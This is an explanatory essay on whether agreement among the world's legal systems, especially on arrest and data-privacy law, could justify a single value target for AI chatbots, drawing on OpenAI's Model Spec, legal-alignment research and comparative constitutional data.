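# Does agreement among the world's legal systems justify one set of values for AI?

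## Why would anyone look to law for an AI model's values?

Companies that build AI chatbots decide how their models should behave before most people use them. For instance, they decide whether a model will help someone find a stranger's home address, what it will write about a religion, and when it will refuse a request. The values and rules that a developer trains a model to follow are called its *value target*. Some developers publish theirs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a constitution.

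The same models answer people in countries whose laws differ sharply on these matters. A developer can use one value target for a model in every country, a *shared value target*, or let the model's behaviour vary by country. One argument for a shared target starts from law. Legal systems with very different histories protect some of the same things, including privacy, speech and dignity. According to this argument, if so many societies have arrived at the same norms, those norms are a good enough basis for a model that serves all of them. Part of the appeal is that an AI company would no longer have to pick the world's values by itself. But the argument combines several claims that need separate support.

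### Who writes a value target, and whom it reaches

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "a target for where we want model behavior to go". Staff train models toward it and test them against it, and they usually write it to run no more than about three months ahead of what the models already do. Any employee can propose a change, and dozens have written parts of the text. People from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also takes feedback from the public, but the company makes the decisions.

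The rules differ in strength. No user can switch off a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Users can change defaults, for example by asking the model to mock them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also has a level of rules that only the company can set, and that it may vary with the product or the user's age. OpenAI could also use that level for country-specific rules, and the *Model Spec* allows behaviour to change "due to local laws".

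In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* regrouped the company's guidance under five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them philosophically and practically similar. Hardly any legal system would object to honesty or care, but problems arise in specific cases, when a user wants something that one country protects and another forbids.

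A value target states what a model is intended to do, and models miss it. Training may lag behind the written target or teach something nobody wanted. OpenAI adds that a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then do something else in an unfamiliar case. Somebody has to measure what the model actually does for a user in Riyadh or Warsaw, because the document doesn't show it.

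One company's text has such wide reach because few organisations can train a leading model. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), only a few countries can do so, and most others have to adapt an existing model. Albergotti's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026) reported that OpenAI adjusts its finished model with further training, because retraining its models for each market would cost too much. A national version therefore starts with the values the company trained into the original.

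A private company currently chooses an AI model's values, and making the model more intelligent would not remove the need for someone to choose. OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, because there are objective standards of success. In ethics, however, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

### What draws researchers to law

*Legal alignment* means designing AI systems to act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. Most directly, a developer can use the content of legal rules as a target, so that a coding agent respects copyright when it builds a website and a sales agent makes no fraudulent claims, whether or not the relevant statute covers machines. Developers can also borrow the methods judges use to interpret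 vague rules, or copy legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. The first use is the one that supplies values, while the other two concern how a model reasons and whom it serves.

One objection to current practice is that companies write the rules for AI models, often opaquely and with little public scrutiny. Democratic lawmaking is more open, at least in principle, because people can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations and sit on juries. Officials in many settings must also give reasons for their decisions, and in American administrative law courts can uphold or overturn a decision based on those reasons.

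Law has also been tested on real disputes, and the resulting court decisions give far more detailed guidance than any company document. Kolt and colleagues point out that a model's instructions on a principle like "uphold fairness" amount to a few short scenarios. Anthropic's 2023 constitution contained principles that could conflict and gave limited guidance on which should take priority, a gap the company tried to close in its 2026 revision. Judges have long dealt with such conflicts and have procedures for them, such as weighing what a restriction achieves against the harm it does.

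Law may be more than a convenient place to look, because judging resembles alignment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares a judge working from precedent with a model working from its training data. Both extend past patterns to new cases, and both need further guidance when the patterns support more than one answer. A judge then turns to considerations such as justice or policy, while an aligned model relies on the principles its developers have tried to instil. Caputo then asks whose values those principles should reflect.

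All this gives a decent case for having a model in Canada follow Canadian law, but a much weaker one for having models everywhere follow whatever the laws of most countries have in common. Canadians elect the parliament that makes their statutes, and they can vote it out. Nobody enacted the overlap between Canadian, Indonesian and Saudi law, no court interprets it, and no electorate can repeal it. Kolt and colleagues tie law's legitimacy to democratic societies under the rule of law, which leaves out many of the countries whose agreement would be needed to justify a shared set of values.

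Legal alignment, as they describe it, tends toward variation rather than one set of values for everyone. One of the design decisions they list is the choice of *jurisdiction*, meaning a territory or body of people under one legal system, such as a country, a US state or the EU. The candidates include where the system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, its user or the people its actions affect are based. A model might have to work out the applicable law case by case, perhaps from location data.

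### A floor with holes in it

The survey calls legal alignment a "lower bound", meaning that it is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be good. Law does not address many moral questions and captures only a small part of what a community values. For example, a developer who wants a model to support its users' long-term health will have to look beyond legal rules.

Law can also require too much. Kolt and colleagues accept that breaking the law is sometimes excusable and occasionally admirable, as in some acts of civil disobedience. They state plainly that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that hurts a minority without the political power to change it. Letting a model choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law, but having it follow all of them could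 magnify any injustice they contain.

This makes "lower bound" an imperfect description. If a good model should refuse to carry out certain laws, then good behaviour requires compliance only with laws that pass some further moral test, and that test cannot simply be the law of the same country. The authors mention one possible source for it, the universal human rights in international law. Agreement among many national legal systems is another candidate. It might give us reason to distrust a rule that nearly every other country rejects, or to build into a model a rule that nearly every country accepts.

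### Three questions about law

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to work out an ex-partner's address and daily routine from bits of information online. Law is relevant to this request in three ways that are easy to confuse.

- **Which laws must the company obey?** Data-protection statutes may limit what the developer can collect and store, with penalties if it breaks them. This is ordinary regulation, and Kolt and colleagues keep it apart from legal alignment because it governs people and organisations.
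- **Which laws should the model follow?** A developer might train the model to act as a law-abiding person would and decline to help with stalking, even where no statute mentions AI. This is the concern of legal alignment.
- **What do the laws of many countries tell us about values?** If most legal systems forbid this kind of snooping, that may be some reason to think the prohibition is right, including for a user whose own country has no such law.

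One of these answers can apply where another does not. A company may have to obey a censorship order that nobody, including the company, takes as a guide to what is good. Countries may also agree on a rule for convenience. A great many require businesses to register, but no one infers that registration is a moral value. The case for giving AI a shared set of values depends mainly on what we can learn about values from agreement among legal systems, and a developer could comply with every applicable statute without learning anything about values.

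### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the reasoning from legal agreement to a shared value target looks like this:

1. Legal systems agree on certain norms.
2. Their agreement is evidence that the norms are sound.
3. The agreement is of a kind that makes it fair to apply the norms to people who never chose them.
4. Norms written for states and persons suit a model.
5. So a model should have these values everywhere.

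The claim that legal systems agree is easiest to defend in general terms, but a model has to respond to particular requests. Two countries that both protect "privacy" may disagree about whether a journalist can publish a politician's medical history. If they do, their agreement on the word gives a developer very little to train a model on.

Agreement among legal systems is stronger evidence for a norm when countries reached it separately, each through its own disputes. If countries copied a statute from a powerful trading partner, their agreement isn't independent evidence, however many of them did so.

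Fairness needs its own step in the argument because being right about a rule doesn't give anyone the authority to impose it. If a company worked out the correct rule on religious satire and built it into a tool people depend on for work, those who live under a different rule and had no say in the decision could still reasonably object. They might object less if their own society already accepted the rule for its own reasons. Whether legal agreement shows such acceptance is a separate question from whether the rule is correct.

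Applying norms made for states and people to an AI model raises a different problem. Constitutional guarantees of free speech mostly restrain governments, and a chatbot's refusal to write a joke is not state punishment. Kolt and colleagues note that lawmakers also write for humans and expect only partial enforcement. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that keeps to the speed limit during a medical emergency. A model that applied an insult law to every draft, private message and joke would enforce it more thoroughly than any police force could.

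Even if this argument succeeded, it would only give a model some values to hold everywhere, with no guidance on matters where legal systems disagree. If it failed, that would not prove that models should have country-specific versions, since a developer might want one set of values for other reasons, such as cost or simplicity.

### One joke, three designs

Take a user in a kingdom that punishes insults to the crown. The user asks a chatbot for a joke about the king.

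Under a shared value target, the model treats the request the same way in every country, but developers could still choose different responses. A developer who values satire would have the model write the joke everywhere, including in this country, while one who wants to stay within the strictest law would have it decline everywhere, even where people mock their monarchs on television.

A *local variant* is a version of a model, or of its rules, that behaves differently for one country. Here the kingdom's version declines or writes something flattering, while users across the border get the joke they asked for. Albergotti described a similar variant. OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate whose chairman is the brother of the president of the United Arab Emirates, on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government's use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the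 chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Local variants can also be harmless. For example, OpenAI is piloting a ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum.

In a *common core with local additions*, some rules hold everywhere and others may change by country within stated limits. The model might withhold the joke in the kingdom, but it would have to tell the user that local law was the reason, and it could not pretend that the king has no critics. OpenAI has committed to a similar approach for ChatGPT. Its bans on enabling severe harms, such as persecution and mass surveillance, apply to every deployment. Localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and when the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

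How much the core protects depends on how broad the legal exception is. In the 2025 text, OpenAI barred localization from overriding its more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government can therefore widen the exception by passing a broader law, within the limits of the fixed prohibitions. One of those forbids using the models for "eroding participation in civic processes", and a ban on jokes about the king might or might not count as that. The promise to disclose omissions covers OpenAI's own consumer products, so a version for a government's internal use might fall outside it.

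Countries differ on laws against insulting the crown, so agreement among legal systems does not directly settle how an AI should handle the joke. It could matter indirectly if countries agree closely enough on the limits of free expression to show that such a law is unacceptable.

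## How can we tell whether legal systems agree?

Whether two legal systems agree depends on what we compare. Two governments may have ratified the same treaty against arbitrary arrest while the police in one of the countries hold critics for months without charge. The countries would agree if we compared treaties but not if we compared police conduct. Claims about *legal convergence*, meaning growing similarity among legal systems in their texts, court decisions or enforcement, have the same problem, because laws can become more alike without people being treated more alike.

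### Arbitrary arrest at five levels

Researchers can compare the treaties countries ratify, the text of their constitutions, their statutes and court doctrine, how those rules are enforced, and what officials do in practice. Arbitrary arrest is a useful test because hardly any government openly defends it.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that most countries have ratified, forbids arbitrary arrest and detention. Agreement is wide at the level of treaties, but ratifying one may change little within a country. Versteeg's *Law versus Norms* followed 103 constitutional rights in 188 countries over 61 years and found that human-rights treaties had a limited effect on which rights countries put in their constitutions.

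Constitutions agree on this norm too. Law and Versteeg (2011), in *The Evolution and Ideology of Global Constitutionalism*, found a ban on arbitrary arrest and detention in 76% of national constitutions in 1946 and 94% in 2006. They counted only explicit bans, so their figures leave out constitutions that promised only "liberty", even if courts had read that word to forbid arbitrary detention. They also did not account for general clauses that let governments limit rights, so a ban with sweeping exceptions counted the same as a strict one.

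Countries start to differ when their statutes and courts determine what "arbitrary" means. Under England's Police and Criminal Evidence Act, police can normally hold a suspect for up to 24 hours without charge, and a court can extend this to 96 hours for serious offences. Singapore's Internal Security Act lets the government hold someone without trial for up to two years at a time. Both governments can say they detain people only as the law allows, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, considers even lawful detention arbitrary if it is unjust or unnecessary.

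Enforcement depends on whether anyone can get a prisoner released. Law and Versteeg report that the share of countries whose constitutions explicitly let judges strike down unconstitutional laws rose from 25% in 1946 to 82% in 2006. But governments can weaken courts without removing that power. In the University of Virginia interview *Do Constitutional Rights Matter?*, Versteeg described how Hungary's government packed the constitutional court with sympathetic judges after 2010 and stripped it of much of its authority.

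Even when constitutions protect the same right, officials may not uphold it. Versteeg gave no figure for arbitrary arrest in that interview, but her figures for related rights are low. Of the countries whose constitutions prohibit torture, 12.3% fully uphold the ban. The figure is 22.9% for fair-trial rights and 26.7% for freedom of expression. Fully upholding a right is a demanding standard, and the United States is among the countries that have broken the ban on torture. Established democracies have also detained large numbers of people, as when Franklin Roosevelt ordered the internment of Japanese Americans.

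Officials can also follow a statute closely and still do what the treaty seems to forbid. The Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights' *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* reports that authorities in Hong Kong have arrested numerous pro-democracy activists, lawmakers and journalists since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. Those arrests had a legal basis, so whether they were arbitrary depends on which meaning of "arbitrary" we use.

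### A shared core and two families

Law and Versteeg produced the best-known measurement of agreement among constitutions. They coded 729 constitutions from 188 countries, covering 1946 to 2006, and reduced the contents to 60 yes-or-no items. Of these, 56 were substantive rights. The average constitution contained 19 of them in 1946 and 33 in 2006. No right appeared in more than 90% of constitutions at the start of the period, but nine did by the end, including these five:

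| Right | Constitutions in 1946 | Constitutions in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression or the press | 87% | 97% |
| Freedom of religion | 81% | 97% |
| Privacy | 83% | 95% |
| No arbitrary arrest or detention | 76% | 94% |
| Women's rights | 35% | 91% |

The index has no item for dignity.

Law and Versteeg compared every pair of constitutions and found that the average similarity score fell slightly, from 0.377 to 0.352, even though constitutions had come to share more rights. Part of the explanation is that the score, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, discounts the overlap we would expect simply because both constitutions contain many rights.

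Suppose two constitutions each contain 20 of the 60 items and share 12. Their score is 0.40. Two others each contain 50 items and share 42, but their score is only 0.04. In each pair, the two constitutions match on 44 of the 60 items, counting items that both leave out. The second pair shares far more rights, but hardly more than two lists of that length would share by chance. The average score can therefore fall slightly even as the common core grows.

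Law and Versteeg considered the average too crude, so they used a method that political scientists apply to voting records. They treated each constitution like a legislator voting yes or no on 60 proposals, one for each right. The method places the constitutions on a map so that, for each right, a straight line separates those that contain it from those that don't, with as few errors as possible. A two-dimensional map correctly classified whether a constitution contained a given right in 89.6% of cases.

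One dimension is how many rights a constitution contains. The other runs from libertarian constitutions, which emphasise protection from the state, especially from detention and physical harm, to statist ones, which give the state broad powers and duties to improve society. In 1946, more than 40% of constitutions were near the middle of this scale, but by 2006 only 20% were. Constitutions grew more similar within the libertarian and statist groups, while the two groups stayed far apart.

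The families group constitutions by their text, so one family can include very different governments. Luxembourg and North Korea both fall on the statist side, and both constitutions include a right to work, rest for workers, free vocational training and some protection of private property. These shared provisions don't show that workers in the two countries have similar freedoms.

Newer data suggest that the lists are still growing. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, used a separate dataset that tracks 102 possible rights in up to 198 countries through 2018. The median country had 24 of these rights in 1946 and 44 in 2018. Longer lists aren't necessarily more similar, as the correlation example illustrates.

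### Promises and practice

In another article, *Sham Constitutions*, Law and Versteeg measured how far governments keep their constitutional promises. They looked at personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. As Law explained in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012), the worst scores go to countries that promise a great deal and deliver little. Sudan came last, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Countries that promise little don't score too badly, no matter how their governments behave.

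That is a sensible way to identify sham constitutions, but it doesn't rank countries by how well they respect rights. A government that tortures prisoners breaks no constitutional promise if its constitution never prohibited torture. To find out whether countries agree in practice, we need to measure their practices separately.

Chilton and Versteeg compared countries' rights on paper with their Human Rights Scores, which combine several datasets on how governments treat people. A score of zero is average, and one unit is one standard deviation. Countries with more rights on paper tended to have worse scores, even after they adjusted for wealth, population and level of democracy. From the 10th to the 90th percentile in number of rights, the score fell from 0.39 to −0.14.

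This could be because young countries with bad records write long lists of rights in the hope of improving, as the same two scholars pointed out in *Three trends in constitutional rights protection*, a Summary, Judgment post about their book. Their 2025 paper therefore also followed countries before and after 96 new constitutions. Countries whose new constitutions had 55 or more rights later scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. They accept that this doesn't establish cause, since long and short constitutions weren't randomly assigned to countries.

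They do have a plausible mechanism. Rights conflict, and a long list gives a government more rights to cite when it wants to restrict another one. They argue that Vladimir Putin's government justified limits on free speech by appealing to religious freedom, human dignity and the protection of children, all of which appear in Russia's 1993 constitution. So two countries can have identical lists and still disagree about which right should prevail, which is often the question in a hard case.

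Practice has also improved overall, with the median country's score rising from 0.01 in 1946 to 0.95 in 2018. But the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles grew over the same period, from about half a point to 2.4 points. Some of that growth may come from changes in the underlying data and from the larger sample, which went from 55 countries to 189. Still, on these figures, governments' treatment of people became less alike while constitutions came to share more rights.

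### Similar problems, similar solutions?

Counting rights also assumes that the same words mean the same thing in different countries. Comparative lawyers have argued about this for decades. In a standard textbook on comparative law, the German scholars Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz advised researchers to presume similarity at first, because societies face similar problems and their legal systems usually solve them in similar ways, though the doctrines may look nothing alike. On their view, researchers should start from the problem and ask how each system deals with it.

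Comparing the purposes of laws can reveal agreement that a search for matching words would miss. A researcher who searches German law for the English writ of habeas corpus, a court order to justify a detention, will not find it under that name. But the German constitution requires police to bring a suspect before a judge no later than the day after the arrest, which serves much the same purpose.

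But Zweigert and Kötz made their presumption for the less political parts of private law, such as commercial contracts, and excluded areas strongly shaped by moral views, such as family law. Limits on speech or on the power to detain are closer to the excluded areas. They also encourage researchers who find a difference to look again for a hidden similarity. That may be good advice for a lawyer drafting a sales contract, but it partly assumes that legal systems agree, which is what we are trying to find out.

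The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand rejects the presumption. In *The Impossibility of ‘Legal Transplants’* (1997), he argues that a rule consists of its words plus the meaning people give them, which depends on local history and legal culture. When another country copies the words, its judges and officials give them a new meaning, so it has a new rule. Legrand renewed his criticism in *Guile and the guise apropos of comparative law as we know it*. Merlin de Andrade, in *Do Legal Theories Travel Freely*, makes the similar point about translation that identical words can carry different assumptions about authority and justice.

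China's data law resembles the EU's on paper, according to the Carr-Ryan Center commentary, but the state keeps its access to personal data without meaningful independent oversight. Comparing the two statutes alone would overstate how much the legal systems agree.

Legrand's argument is less convincing if it means that copying never produces agreement. A drug law means different things to a dealer, a casual user and their neighbours in the same city, yet we still speak of one law. Some differences in meaning also have little effect on results. If courts in two countries would release the same prisoner, their agreement matters to the prisoner even if the judges have different ideas about liberty.

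Zweigert and Kötz are right that we should look past a rule's wording to what it does, and Legrand is right that we can't assume a copied rule does the same thing in the country that adopts it. One way to check is to give lawyers in several countries the same facts and ask what would happen to the person involved.

### How rules spread

Countries rarely write a constitution from scratch. Goderis and Versteeg (2014), in *The diffusion of constitutional rights*, distinguish four ways rights spread: coercion, competition, learning and acculturation. Acculturation is a form of imitation, and *Transnational diffusion*, a review of research on how policies spread, calls it emulation.

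Under coercion, a stronger state imposes a rule or penalizes states that refuse it. Many British colonies received ready-made bills of rights at independence, so they at least did not choose freely among alternatives. Under competition, governments offer rights to attract investors and skilled workers. In learning, drafters see how a rule has worked elsewhere and conclude that it would work for them. Imitation requires no such conclusion, because a government may adopt a right just to look like a respectable state. Of the four, only learning requires anyone to judge the rule to be good, so how a rule spread affects how much weight the resulting agreement deserves.

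Real cases mix these motives. Law and Versteeg describe how Japan adopted a constitution and a parliament in the late nineteenth century, partly to persuade Western powers that it was a "civilized" state. Those powers gave up their special legal privileges in Japan soon afterwards. Japan was imitating other countries, but it was also responding to pressure from stronger ones and got something valuable in return.

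Goderis and Versteeg recorded which of 108 rights appeared in constitutions written since the Second World War, then used a statistical model to test whether a country's choices followed those of countries connected to it. Countries tended to follow their former coloniser and countries that shared their legal tradition or religion. This is good evidence that nations don't all write their constitutions independently.

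The pattern is weaker evidence of why countries adopt the same right. Two countries with the same religion may do so because one copied the other, or because similar beliefs led both to it. Even if one did copy the other, we can't tell from the texts whether the drafters who copied the right admired it or wanted foreign approval.

Studies of a single right can reveal more about why countries adopt it. *The constitutional codification of academic freedom over time and space* traces how constitutions came to protect academic freedom. Examples in nearby countries and the growth of higher education both helped it spread. But a sizeable share of the countries that adopted it did so insincerely, and in some regions governments seem to have used the right to gain legitimacy.

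### The abstraction problem

Almost any two legal systems agree if we state the norm vaguely enough. England and Singapore agree that nobody should be arrested arbitrarily, and that police need a legal basis for an arrest. They disagree about whether a minister may have a citizen held for two years without trial as a security risk. We can fairly describe norms about arrest at either level of detail, so someone who wants to report agreement can choose the vaguer one.

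Researchers who build an index must decide how broadly to define each right. Law and Versteeg combined the privacy of the home, correspondence, family life and personal data into one right to privacy. A constitution that only protects homes from searches therefore counts as protecting privacy, just like one that covers all four. This was reasonable because they wanted to ignore differences in drafting style. But we can't tell from their 95% figure for privacy how many constitutions protect personal data, only that the share is no higher than 95%.

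Comparing laws in too much detail causes the opposite mistake. If one country requires a judge to review an arrest within 24 hours and another allows 48, a very literal comparison would count this as a disagreement, though both countries are trying to prevent the same abuse.

How specific a norm must be depends on the decision it has to settle. Suppose a security official asks a chatbot to search social media posts for government critics to detain. The official can sincerely agree that arbitrary arrest is wrong, and add that a statute authorises these arrests. The ban on arbitrary arrest found in 94% of constitutions therefore doesn't settle whether the chatbot should help. That decision requires a narrower norm, such as one against detaining people for peaceful criticism. A developer who wants to base the narrower norm on legal agreement has to count the countries that accept it, and then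 check whether their courts and police apply it.

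## How far has privacy law converged?

The argument from legal agreement is strongest for data privacy, because most governments have now passed a law on it. Sweden enacted the first national one in 1973. By March 2025, the Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf had counted 172 countries with such laws, as reported in *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year joined the list over those 52 years, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. By 2023, only 18% of UN member states had neither a data privacy law nor a bill in progress, according to Greenleaf's figures in MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*.

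### Why one count is 172 and another is 144

At about the same time, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counted 144 countries with a comprehensive national privacy law. The count, published in Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, excludes the United States, which has separate laws for different industries and states instead.

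Greenleaf uses a less demanding definition of a data privacy law and a broader definition of a country. *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws* (2013) based its definition of a data privacy law largely on the two earliest international agreements on the subject, and treated separate legal jurisdictions as countries. His *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (2015) gave Hong Kong, Jersey and Dubai's financial centre their own entries. It also listed the United States for its Privacy Act of 1974, which covers only federal agencies. If his 2025 list follows the same rules, he and the IAPP could agree about what every law contains and still report different totals.

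The IAPP counted 137 countries with privacy laws in Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*, and its total has since risen to 179 out of 240 jurisdictions, according to Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. The share of the world's population covered by these laws barely changed, from 79.3% to about 80%. The total can rise without covering many more people because it counts Monaco the same as India. Most of the increase probably came from small places, or from counting territories separately.

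### What the laws have in common

Under a typical data privacy law, a gym that collects its members' phone numbers needs a lawful basis, such as their consent. It has to tell members why it wants the numbers, and it can't later sell the numbers to an insurer. Members can ask to see what the gym holds about them and have mistakes corrected. The gym must keep the data secure, and in many countries it must report a leak. If it breaks these rules, a regulator can investigate.

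Freshfields' *Global trends in privacy laws* lists most of these duties as the usual core of privacy law, and MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* adds limits on how much data an organisation collects and what it uses the data for. Cullen International (2026) compared 14 jurisdictions, including China, India, Kenya and the United States, and found that ten have a single data protection authority that enforces the rules.

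The purpose limit is much more specific than a constitutional right to "privacy", and specific enough to guide a model. If a gym employee asks an AI assistant for a member's phone number so that he can ask her out, the limit gives the assistant, in most of the world, a reason to decline.

The agreement gets weaker as the rules get more detailed. Freshfields found that Europe and many other regions are moving apart on the role of consent. A European company can often rely on another basis, such as a contract or its own "legitimate interest", where a company elsewhere would need consent. Individual rights also vary widely. New Zealand, for example, gives people no general right to object to the use of their data, although the EU considers its law good enough to let European data flow there freely.

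### How Europe's rules spread

Many of these laws resemble each other because their drafters used EU law as a model. The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In *Now 157 Countries* (2022), Greenleaf reviewed twelve new laws and found that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of them. In MLex's article, he estimates that up to 67 countries outside Europe show significant GDPR influence.

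Part of the explanation is the *Brussels effect*, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies want access to its market. A company with European customers has to follow the GDPR for them, and may find it cheaper to run one system for everyone. Once it has paid for that system, it has less reason to oppose a similar law at home.

Governments also have a reason to bring their privacy laws closer to the EU's. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a country if the European Commission decides that the country's protection is essentially equivalent to Europe's. Without this *adequacy decision*, companies usually need special contracts or other safeguards for each transfer. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that South Korea received its decision after it amended its law in 2020 to put all data protection powers in one commission.

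A treaty also promotes convergence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights body with more members than the EU, opened Convention 108 on data protection for signature in 1981. Countries outside Europe can join it, as Uruguay did. The council's 2018 update, known as Convention 108+, brought the treaty closer to the GDPR. When the European Commission judges whether a country's data protection is adequate, it takes into account whether the country has joined the convention.

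So the 172 laws do not amount to 172 separate judgments that data privacy matters. CEPA thinks countries followed Europe partly because they shared its concerns and partly to keep data flowing. It suspects that Kenya and Rwanda did so mainly to gain access to the EU market.

But trade pressure can't explain all of this convergence. Greenleaf counted 99 countries with data privacy laws by mid-2013, five years before the GDPR applied. Many had already borrowed from Europe by then. CNIL's *The European model* cites his 2012 finding that laws elsewhere closely resembled the 1995 directive. Countries also changed some of what they borrowed. Malaysia adopted the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but Peru set a stricter 48-hour deadline, and Singapore left out several of the individual rights. These choices suggest that drafters considered at least some of the rules on their merits.

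### Europe and America are both rewriting their rules

The EU may soon change the GDPR, which other countries have copied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that one amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might fall outside the law even if someone could use it to identify a person.

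The member states rejected that change when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026. But they would let companies train AI on personal data without consent when they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. They would also allow some use of sensitive data in AI development, with safeguards. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The campaign group noyb called the plan "digital expropriation" of Europeans in *AI* (2026). None of this is law yet. The two sides can negotiate only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

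The United States still has no general federal privacy law for businesses. By July 2026, 24 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, 20 of which were in effect, according to a vendor's guide, *International U.S. data privacy laws and regulations you need to know*. MLex found that at least nine states had adopted GDPR terms such as "data controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data).

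A Republican bill in the House of Representatives, the SECURE Data Act, would replace state privacy laws with one national standard. Supporters told a hearing in June 2026 that this would make compliance easier for small businesses, while opponents objected that it would weaken stronger state laws such as California's (IANS, *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection*, 2026). The Republican congressman Brett Guthrie argued for a lighter law: "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate." Greenleaf argues in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions to existing laws now matter more than new ones, and this may well be right. If so, the number of countries with privacy laws could keep rising while their rules become less alike.

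### Privacy from whom?

In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004), the Yale legal historian James Whitman argues that even Europeans and Americans tend to mean different things by "privacy". In his account, Europeans think of it mainly as a form of dignity. They want control over their name, image and what strangers can find out about them, so the typical threat is a newspaper or a company that trades in personal details. Americans think of it mainly as liberty from the state, above all in their own homes, so the typical threat is a police officer without a warrant.

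Whitman used this contrast to explain why each side finds the other's law strange. Americans tolerate credit agencies collecting their payment histories and selling them to lenders, a practice many Europeans find humiliating. Some European governments can reject the name that parents choose for a baby, which few Americans would accept.

Whitman acknowledged that the contrast is one of emphasis. European law also limits the state. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that had made phone companies keep everybody's call records for the police. Many American states also let people sue a publisher for exposing intimate facts of no public concern. Still, the difference matters for an AI model, because a request for advice on hiding from police surveillance raises the central American concern about privacy, while a request to dig up a neighbour's past raises the European one.

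China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, differs more from the GDPR. CEPA describes it as less detailed and notes that it doesn't directly address privacy, which Chinese law treats as a separate concept. China does enforce the law. In 2022 its regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion, partly under this law.

The law constrains the state much less. It formally covers government agencies, but they can collect data without consent to carry out their legal duties, and they needn't tell people when doing so would impede those duties. If an agency breaks the rules, a higher authority usually orders it to correct its conduct. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is part of the party-state. European police also have exemptions, and the GDPR doesn't cover national security, but people in the EU can challenge surveillance in courts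 that the government doesn't control.

CEPA says that India's 2023 privacy law gives the government a vast array of exemptions and that Moldova's law binds only private organisations. People in such countries may have strong privacy rights against a shop but very few against the police.

Some laws also had nobody to enforce them for years. Greenleaf's 2015 tables show more than a dozen countries with a privacy law but no specialised regulator, including Japan and India then. The Seychelles had passed its law in 2003 but still hadn't brought it into force. Indonesia passed a law similar in many ways to the GDPR in 2022 but had no supervisory body by mid-2025, though Simpson reports that it has since introduced one. Uganda has a regulator, but CEPA notes criticism that a lack of clear penalties has weakened its authority. Mexico's 2025 reform gave people a new right to object to some uses of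 their data, but the system has no independent oversight. In a count of countries with privacy laws, each of these can add one to the total, the same as France, where companies face fines of up to 4% of their global revenue under the GDPR.

### One old conviction in four places

Suppose a user gives a chatbot a woman's full name and asks whether she has a criminal record. Fifteen years ago a court convicted her of shoplifting. She served her sentence and has never held public office. A local newspaper's report of the conviction is still online, and the chatbot would find it in a web search.

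The European Union's leading case on removing links from search results is *Google Spain* (2014). A Google search for Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property over debts he had long since settled. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, excessive or no longer relevant. The newspaper could keep its pages online. The GDPR now contains a broader *right to erasure*, with exceptions for freedom of expression and other public interests.

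In 2019 the same court applied this reasoning to information about criminal proceedings. A search engine has to weigh, among other things, how serious the offence was, how much time has passed and whether the person plays a role in public life. The woman has a good case on those criteria, though how far outside the EU such a removal must reach is a separate dispute. A chatbot that searches the web for a name does much the same thing as Google, so a court could well apply the same test.

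European courts have sometimes gone further and ordered changes to the newspaper archive itself. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgian order that made the newspaper *Le Soir* remove a driver's name from an online article about a fatal crash he had caused in 1994. But in 2018 the same court ruled against two men who wanted German media to remove their names from archived reports about their murder of a well-known actor.

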